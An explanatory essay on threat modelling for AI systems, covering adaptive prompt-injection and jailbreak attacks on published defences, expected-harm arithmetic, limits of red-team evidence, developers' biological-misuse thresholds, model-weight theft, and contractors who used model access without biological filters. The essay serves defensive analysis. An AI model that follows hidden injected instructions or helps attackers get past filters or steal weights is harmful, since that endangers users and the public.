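Today's attackers are a poor guide to how well a new defence will hold up, because they haven't had to get past it yet. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their approach to defeat it. They assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. If a defence survives such an attacker, it is more likely because the defence is strong than because the tester made too little effort.

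Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. The options were gradient methods, a model that learned from its successes, an automated search, and human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online contest. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system.

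Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Two of them are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded against these two, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Contest participants also found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

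These results conflict less with those of Apruzzese and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable against LLMs and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. They also say expert humans routinely outperform existing automated attacks. An attacker can be formidable against an LLM without doing any mathematics, so the remaining disagreement is about how much effort real attackers will make.

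The same thing had already happened with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites a later study that broke 13 more. The developers of those 13 had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, so developers may not be the best people to attack their own defences.

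#### Results from 2026

Newer tests of AI agents support the case for adaptive testing, though some of the gaps are smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had looked best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

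*AutoDojo* tested ten defences on five models and also found that fixed tests often overestimate protection. Vague requests from users were especially risky. In November, *MetaPI* (2026) reported that no existing defence was both highly secure and highly useful under realistic, adaptive testing. Usefulness matters because a developer could make the email assistant perfectly safe by preventing it from reading email.

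A defence outside the model, such as software that limits which tools an agent may use, might hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says it is too early to tell. Developers have mostly tested these defences on attacks that predate them, and nobody has independently tested the whole group with adaptive attacks. The email assistant's approval step is a simple defence of this kind, and Microsoft's testers often got past approval steps in other agents.

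Adaptive tests can also be too weak. When *MetaPI* used a GPT model as the attacker, the model succeeded only 29% of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write the attacks. A real attacker would switch to another model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, tried an automated adaptive attack that received no useful feedback and so could not improve. The paper sensibly does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

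Like other red-team results, these success rates are a poor guide to how often real attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how many resources an attacker would need to break it. An adaptive attacker also needs feedback, and the rival cannot see what the user's assistant does with a hidden instruction. The rival could buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it, but this would be less useful if the user's company had changed the settings.

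### When attackers have a reason to adapt

Adaptive tests show that attackers could get past a defence, but not that they would bother. Apruzzese and colleagues' point about cost offers a way to estimate this:

expected profit = chance of success × value of success − cost of the attack

Suppose the email assistant's developers add a filter for known hidden instructions. The figures in this example are invented. Copying a known instruction costs an attacker $10, and developing a new one costs $2,000. Without the filter, both instructions work 40% of the time. With it, the known instruction works 1% of the time and the new one 30%. The contract is worth $20,000 to the rival. The opportunist writes to 5,000 mailboxes, and each success is worth $5.

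| Attacker | Instruction | Profit without filter | Profit with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Known | $7,990 | $190 |
| Rival | New | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Opportunist | Known | $9,990 | $240 |
| Opportunist | New | $8,000 | $5,500 |

Before the filter is added, both attackers do better with the known instruction, so an analyst who studied incidents would see only simple attacks. Once it is in place, both do better with a new instruction. A team that tested the filter only on known instructions would report that it had cut the success rate from 40% to 1%, but these two attackers would soon succeed 30% of the time.

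The filter still helps, since it reduces both attackers' profits and would deter someone with less to gain. Developing a new instruction costs $2,000 regardless of how many mailboxes the opportunist writes to. With only 1,000 mailboxes it would lose money, and the opportunist prefers it only with more than about 1,370. An attack that looks too expensive for one victim may therefore be worthwhile against a popular product. Once somebody has developed it, others may be able to copy it for $10.

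The cost of adapting may also fall. *AutoDojo* describes attacks in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tries it on the target, work that once needed a patient person. If this cut the cost from $2,000 to $200, the opportunist would need only about 130 mailboxes.

### Which attacker to assume

The choice of attacker should depend on the decision that the team has to make.

| Decision | Attacker to assume | Reason |
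|---|---|---|
| Which weakness to fix first | One who takes the cheapest route available now | A costly defence does little good while an easier route is open |
| What monitoring should look for | One who behaves like those in recent incidents | Staff need to recognise attacks that are already happening |
| Whether a defence works | One who knows the defence and adapts to it | Attackers can study the defence after its release |
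| Whether to give an agent a power that could cause irreversible harm | One who can make the model do anything | Nobody can undo the harm after the first successful attack |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | One with full access and plenty of time | Attackers can compute gradients, and the developer cannot recall the model |

For the email assistant, the first row probably supports protecting passwords over training the model to resist elaborate attacks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* similarly recommends dealing with easy weaknesses before complex ones. Records of misuse from accounts Anthropic banned would be more useful for the second row than for the third, because they describe what attackers did before meeting the next defence.

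For the third row, a team with limited resources can base its testing budget on what the attacker stands to gain. With a 30% chance of winning a contract worth $20,000, the rival could spend up to $6,000 before the attack became unprofitable. Testers who spend much less than that trying to get past the filter haven't really imitated the rival. This calculation doesn't apply to an adversary who isn't seeking profit, such as a government that wants one person's mail at almost any price.

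Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. A team can accept both views by keeping the lightweight filter and designing the rest of the assistant on the assumption that the filter will sometimes fail.

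## What each kind of evidence says about likelihood and priority

Even a team that imagines its attackers realistically will usually find more attack paths than it can close at once, so it has to decide which to close first by judging how likely each is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Likelihood is the third point of dispute between outside-in and inside-out threat modelling, because adversary goals, red-team findings and incidents each give only partial evidence of it.

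### Three numbers for each path

One way to rank attack paths is by the harm they can be expected to cause in a year. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the organisation SaferAI, calculates this by multiplying three terms:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

This example uses two invented paths into the email assistant. On path X, a rival tries to steal a particular contract by hiding an instruction in a shared document. On path Y, opportunists send the same hidden instruction to many mailboxes. The harm is in thousands of dollars.

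| Path | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 60% | 10 | 12 |
| Y | 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 50 |

A red team would rank X above Y because each attempt at X is twelve times as likely to succeed, and an analyst who looked only at impact would also put X first. Once the team includes the number of attempts, Y ranks first because it does about four times as much damage overall.

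Counting attempts isn't enough either. With 200 attempts a year, Y would still be much more common than X, but its expected harm would be 10, slightly below X's 12. Y's expected harm exceeds X's only above 240 attempts a year, so to rank the two, the team only needs to know whether the true number is above or below 240.

Incidents are the best evidence of how often attackers try, since testers choose how often to attack. Red-team exercises are the best evidence of the chance of success, because testers can count their failures as well as their successes. The harm per success usually has to be estimated by analysing goals and impacts, because testers stop before doing real damage and a theft from one company is weak evidence of what another company's contract is worth.

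Incident records mostly contain successful attacks. If victims report 50 thefts a year by path Y and 5% of attempts succeed in tests, there were probably about 1,000 attempts. The 50 thefts already reflect both the number of attempts and the success rate, so the team can rank today's threats without separating the two. It needs the separate figures to predict what a new defence would change.

### Which term is least certain

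SaferAI tried this approach on nine scenarios in which criminals or governments use AI for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each term, discussed their disagreements and estimated again.

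The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the other quantities have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

Better red teaming may therefore do little to settle a ranking. If path Y has a 5% success rate and could attract from 100 to 10,000 attempts a year, its expected harm is between 5 and 500. Measuring the success rate more precisely won't show whether Y is worse than X.

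A commenter on SaferAI's post suggested asking experts to estimate the total damage directly. The commenter argued that experts who agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total must disagree about the model that connects the two, and that the organisers' choice of model hides this disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that estimating each term separately shows where the risk comes from. It would like to check its detailed estimates against direct ones, which seems the best answer to the objection, but it hasn't had the time or money.

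### Counting attempts the same way

A team can multiply these terms only if "attempt" means the same thing in each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a study that compared two ways of attacking a model. For one method, the study checked a single response to each harmful request. For the other, it generated 392 responses and counted a success if the best one was harmful. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries:

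1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

A team that multiplied the 98% from such a study by the number of emails attackers send would overstate the harm almost a hundredfold.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a developer's report on its tests of a model) includes both ways of counting. In one set of tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. An extra safeguard cut the success rate per attempt by 78%, to 2.05%, but cut the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded by only 42%, to 18. The safeguard would do much more against an opportunist who tries each mailbox once than against a rival who keeps trying.

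The success rate also depends on who attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. At those rates, path Y's 1,000 attempts would succeed between 5 and 85 times. Criminals may succeed less often than the contestants, who knew they were attacking an AI agent, or more often if they copy only the attacks that worked.

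Errors in judging success matter most when the true success rate is low. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and an automated judge recognises 90% of the successes but mistakes 2% of the failures for successes. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give puts the average reported rate at 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%, and most of those reported successes would be failures.

Chouldechova and colleagues add that much red teaming isn't meant to measure anything, so a team shouldn't treat a result such as "three testers got in" as a probability.

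### How attackers respond to a fix

The number of attempts can change as soon as the team improves a defence. Suppose a new filter lowers path Y's chance of success from 5% to 1%. Before the filter, the expected harm from X and Y together was 62. The table shows four ways attackers might respond, again with invented numbers.

| Attackers' response | Attempts on Y | Harm from Y | Attempts on X | Harm from X | Total |
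|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They change nothing | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Most give up | 100 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| They send five times as many emails | 5,000 | 50 | 2 | 12 | 62 |
| Half stop using Y, and a few turn to X | 500 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 65 |

The same filter could cut total harm by 79% or slightly increase it. Sending more emails is a realistic response because it costs little.

The commenter on SaferAI's post raised this problem too, arguing that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable and that defenders would spend more if they lost too much money. SaferAI agreed, and said that the static nature of its models is probably their biggest drawback for now. The models treat the terms as independent and assume that defences stay the same.

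Incident records from before a fix are weak evidence about attempts afterwards. The team can still start from them, but it should calculate the result for several ways attackers might respond to the fix and watch which one occurs.

### What a test with no successes proves

Suppose the team tests the new filter with 300 hidden instructions and none works. The success rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 300 attempts to miss. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the team can solve for the rate p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

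(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The test is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. When no trial succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The confidence level doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand.

A failure rate of 1% can still cause a lot of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of requests it will receive.

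| True success rate | Chance of a clean test of 300 trials | Expected successes in a million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

A test that finds no failures is still useful evidence about common failures, as Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* against the view that such tests are almost worthless. Kaur compares how likely a result is under two possible failure rates. A clean test of 300 trials is about 4.5 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is a good reason to favour the lower rate. But it is only 1.16 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it gives the team little help in choosing between those two rates.

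A single success in a test proves that an attack is possible, but it can also be evidence that the success rate is low. One success in 520 trials favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five successes.

### Why attacks are not random samples

The calculation assumes 300 independent trials drawn at random from the attacks the assistant will face. Red-team tests rarely meet that description.

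Because testers learn as they go, Kaur counts a session in which an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in response to the last, as one trial. If the 300 instructions came from three such sessions, the team has only three trials, and finding no successful attacks is consistent with a success rate of up to 63% in similar sessions.

Many test prompts also resemble one another. If the team wrote 30 basic instructions and made ten versions of each, a version will tend to fail when others of the same instruction fail. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Anthropic's coding tests show that such clustering can be strong. In nine of the 40 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had had the same independent 9.26% chance of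 success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40.

Real attackers don't choose wordings at random. If one wording in 1,000 gets past the filter, a random sample of 300 will probably miss it. But an attacker who finds it can share it with everyone, and the success rate in real attacks could then be far higher than 0.1%. Kaur notes that a test that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on harm in actual use unless the team has reason to think the tested prompts resemble the ones people will send.

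If attacks fail in one setting, that doesn't show they will fail in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

#### A clean result in 369 trials

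One result in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 shows several of these problems. In the coding tests, a safety filter sent an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks on the older model succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself, and no attack among them succeeded.

An upper limit of about 0.8%, from dividing 3 by 369, would be misleading because the filter selected the 369 requests, so they are probably not typical. They also came from a small set of scenarios, and the attacker had trained against earlier Claude models. In a separate benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered 5,471 requests directly and four attacks succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, 369 independent trials would produce no successes about three-quarters of the time.

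Headlines can make a test with no successful attacks sound more conclusive than it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% in similar ones.

#### Testing the testers

A team can learn more from a clean test if it knows how good the testers are. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attack on a system known to be vulnerable. The email assistant's team could try its hidden instructions on a version without the filter. If the instructions fail there too, their failure against the filter is little evidence that the filter works.

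The testers must also be able to tell weak systems from strong ones. Suppose a team of experts breaks into 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. Failure to break in is then nine times as likely with a strong system as with a weak one. Kaur calculates that a team using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 of them to get equally strong evidence on whether the failure rate is 0.1% or half that. If the experts broke into 85% of strong systems instead of 10%, failure to break in would be only 1.5 times as likely with a strong system as with a weak one. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a red team is good at measuring security.

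### Microsoft's priority rule

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft rejects the usual practice of ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. It argues that this fails for AI systems with so many users that even one-in-a-million failures are frequent. Multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood can create "false comfort" and pressure to dismiss the risk.

Microsoft proposes using impact to set priorities and likelihood to shape the response, so severe risks get attention however rare they are. Rare but severe failures may call for human review, while frequent failures need automated controls.

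The point about scale is consistent with the three-term formula. With 3 billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 3,000 times a day. If each failure costs $10, the expected harm is about $11 million a year. The mistake is to multiply impact by the likelihood per interaction and leave out the number of interactions.

Taken literally, the rule can also put threats in the wrong order. It would rank path X above path Y because a single success on X does ten times as much harm, even though Y does more damage over the year. If "impact" means total annual damage, the rule gives the right order, but then impact already includes likelihood.

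Microsoft has a better argument when a path's likelihood is rated low mainly because nobody knows the true figure. Suppose path Z would do 10,000 units of harm, someone tries it once a year, and the team guesses that the chance of success is 0.01%. The expected harm is 1 unit a year, which puts Z at the bottom of the list. But 300 trials without a success can't rule out a success rate of 1%, which would raise the expected harm to 100 and put Z at the top, so Microsoft is right to advise looking more closely. Expected harm also doesn't show that a company might survive losing $50,000 every year but not $10 million at once.

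Impact should also determine how much evidence a team demands before it calls a threat unlikely. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. The regulator would need at least 915 trials without a failure before approving the release. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would need about 92,000.

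A team could therefore plan for every harm it couldn't recover from, whatever its estimated likelihood, and rank the rest by expected harm. Microsoft's advice about responses fits both groups. With only two attempts a year on path X, a person can review requests to send contracts, but a thousand on path Y need an automatic filter.

### Why Anthropic adds its scores

Anthropic also doesn't multiply the components of the misuse score it used to rate the 832 banned accounts, but for a different reason. Guru and colleagues explain that the product would be zero whenever the actor, the model's contribution or the impact scored zero, even if the other two were alarming.

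In one example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally creates an attack program that can spread by itself, with no malicious intent. In another, someone with malicious intent uses Claude to build working malware, but there's no sign yet of a victim. Anthropic would want to notice both.

The following points, on a scale from 0 to 10 for each component, are invented.

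| Case | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware, no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Minor attack with slight damage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Adding puts the malware first, and multiplying puts it last. For an investigator deciding which account to examine, adding gives the more sensible order.

Multiplying is a problem partly because of what the zero means. In the malware case, it means that nobody has found a victim yet, not that the malware is harmless. If the analyst entered an estimate of the potential harm instead, multiplying would not erase the risk. In an attack path, a zero can mean that a step is impossible. If the email assistant has no way to send data out, an attack that depends on sending data out will fail however determined the rival is, but adding the scores for each step would still show a risk.

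Adding the points also gives odd results. With the same invented points, someone with the worst possible intentions who got no help from the model and did no damage would score 10, more than the person who carried out the minor attack.

Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The total isn't a probability, because it doesn't refer to any event that might or might not happen. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a successful attack, or twice the danger of a score of 30. A threat modeller can use the scores to decide which accounts to study first, but shouldn't enter them in the formula for expected harm.

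## Threats that have not yet occurred

The fourth point of dispute between the two approaches is how to treat threats that have not yet occurred. There is no public case of anyone building a biological weapon with an AI system's help, and no leading developer has announced the theft of its best model's weights. An inside-out analyst therefore has no completed attack path to start from in either case. An outside-in analyst can start from the adversary's goal, but could just as easily write a scenario for something that will never happen.

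The absence of recorded incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If incidents happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/T, the same rule that applies to a test with no successes. Anthropic released its first model with stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, so such models have been in use for about a year and a half. Seeing no incidents in that time is compatible with a rate of up to two a year. Lowering that limit to one a century would take 300 years without an incident.

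Some threats are new only in their scale. No automated cyberattack has shut down a country's hospitals, but smaller automated attacks have occurred. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that took login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

### From an actor to a threshold

AI developers address threats that have not yet occurred mainly through safety frameworks, which say what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve developers have published such a framework. A developer starts by naming an actor and a harmful outcome, then lists the steps between them, asks which steps a model would make easier, sets a threshold for the model's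 ability to help with those steps, and tests whether the model reaches it.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report applies this to known biological weapons. The actor is an individual or small group with modest resources that wants to kill many people. Anthropic fears that a model could raise novices to the level of experts. It gives biological weapons priority over chemical ones because it thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to notice.

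An attacker has to complete every step of a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has five steps and a group of novices has a 20% chance of completing each. Their chance of success is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. A model that raises one step to 80% makes success four times as likely. A model that raises every step to only 40% makes it 32 times as likely, so modest help with every step can be more dangerous than excellent help with one.

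Anthropic tested planning, one part of this chain, in a controlled trial. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Improvement over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
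| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic set its threshold at 2.8×, which corresponds to a score of 70%. Opus 4's average was lower, but its margin of error ran from 50% to 76%, so the trial didn't settle whether the model was above or below the threshold. All the participants made critical errors. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them, and left Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ones.

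The ratio is an awkward measure because its maximum depends on the control group's score. No plan can score more than 100%, so with a control group at 25% the largest possible improvement is 4×. If the control group reached 40%, perhaps because free tools on the internet had improved, the maximum would fall to 2.5× and no model could reach 2.8×.

Having a good plan is also far from having a weapon. Anthropic gives three reasons why its results are hard to translate into real risk: it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical laboratory knowledge matters, and the tests have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Newer tests cover more of the steps between a plan and a weapon. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three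 harmless organisms. In another, the model predicted which hypotheses 21 experimental results would support. Academics had not yet shared those results publicly, so the model could not have memorised them.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological misuse

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table paraphrases their provisions on biological misuse. Google DeepMind's threshold follows the wording of version 3.0, from September 2025.

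| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential | The model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
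| Further level | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Tracked Capability Levels, added in version 3.1 |
| Response | At least the protections it introduced for Opus 4, covering more uses at the further level | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at the further level, safeguards during development too | Mitigation plans, with some measures in place before a model reaches the threshold |

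Anthropic and OpenAI define the attacker at their main threshold by training, whereas Google DeepMind does so by resources. Google DeepMind's threshold also refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack. Testing a model cannot measure that number, so the company needs a threat model before it can interpret its tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a recent model, therefore has a separate section on threat modelling for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

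OpenAI's main threshold doesn't specify what share of novices a model would have to enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that it could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed in the first case and all 10,000 in the second. OpenAI may soon replace the wording, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

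In Anthropic's threat model for new weapons, the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The AI model would have to let this team achieve what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

That detail makes the threshold easier to test, but it is recent. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold from models that can "significantly help" such attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) says the change tracks the threat better. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August risk report, its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Under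 the old wording, Anthropic might have had to announce that its models met the threshold.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a threshold, especially when a decision is pending. This seems right, because a threshold written in advance is useful for constraining a company that would later prefer to release the model, and it can't do that if the company can change it.

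Outsiders can do little to check the judgement either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but says the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of these risks, although it had arranged outside reviews of other risks. The review also says that one automated test may have given the model too few resources, and estimates that human participants had two to ten times as many.

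### The people Anthropic left out

An attacker who wants dangerous help from a model has to get past its safeguards, so Anthropic's February report covered jailbreaks, stolen weights, and users with permission to bypass its filters. It did not cover the contractors who rate and test models.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic later discovered that its biological filters had not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, often without screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have gained access by taking a job with one of the vendors.

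Anthropic then had Claude search the human side of those conversations. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red teaming, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought other unknown gaps were more likely.

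Outside-in threat modelling failed here, on a threat for which it is usually the only option. The analysts described the attacker and the outcome in detail but missed an easy route between them. Evidence about how the company's systems actually worked was enough to reveal that route without a biological attack, and a red team could have gathered that evidence earlier by asking what a new contractor could do on the first day.

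### Stealing a model's weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model without any filters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, grades possible attackers by how much they can spend on one operation.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
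| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on ordinary business | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

These grades are more useful to design against than "a sophisticated attacker". Anthropic's policy uses them this way. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for known biological weapons, and security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level for new ones, which should stop most grade 4 attackers.

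Nevo and colleagues also list 38 attack routes. Attackers have already used many of the general routes, though mostly against other targets. Intruders used a supplier's software in the SolarWinds campaign and a tampered developer tool in the October 2026 theft from Binance. Stuxnet reached machines that had no internet connection. In 2023 somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had been sharing with approved researchers. Researchers have demonstrated the other routes mostly in laboratories. Batina and colleagues (2019), for example, recovered a small neural network by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

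Two incidents at Anthropic came close to the outcome without theft of the weights. The Next Web reports that a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key, which gave them unauthorised use of several models. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological filters. Separately, Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers and training their own models on them.

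An attack tree with "steal the weights" at its root would include neither incident. The analyst could fix this by replacing the root with a broader goal, "use the model's abilities without its safeguards", and making theft one branch.

### Putting numbers on each step

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, even if no incident has occurred. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then use the scenarios to model each risk with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate its probability and severity. Developers can choose a suitable number of scenarios and express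 the estimates in words, so two companies could comply with very different amounts of work. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

SaferAI has gone further and quantified the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to the nine cyberattack scenarios mentioned earlier. Each model first estimates the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage if attackers had no AI assistance. It splits the chance of success into attack stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK.

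The experts then look at a model's scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software, and estimate how a model with those scores would change each quantity. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this with Cybench alone. For the nine-scenario study, the researchers also used LLMs to simulate experts, which let them cover more scenarios than the human experts had time for.

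Finally, a Bayesian network combines the estimates in a diagram where each quantity has a range of possible values that can depend on the others. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity and calculates the resulting harm, which produces a range of outcomes instead of a single figure.

The range can be very wide, because the experts disagreed so much about attempts and damage. Suppose the number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the damage by another factor of 10, and the chance of success by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 28:

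10^√(1² + 1² + 0.3²) ≈ 28

Knowing the chance of success perfectly would only reduce this to 26. The problem is worse for biological weapons, because there are very few past attempts from which to estimate the first quantity. These models are therefore better for finding which step contributes most to the risk than for deciding whether the total is acceptable.

### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

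In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software first. Attackers had already used weaker Claude models in real intrusions, but the evidence that Mythos Preview was more dangerous came from tests.

The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The tests supported part of Anthropic's case. If the trend is a good guide, they also suggest that the restriction could give defenders several months before other models caught up. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class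 in June, with safeguards.

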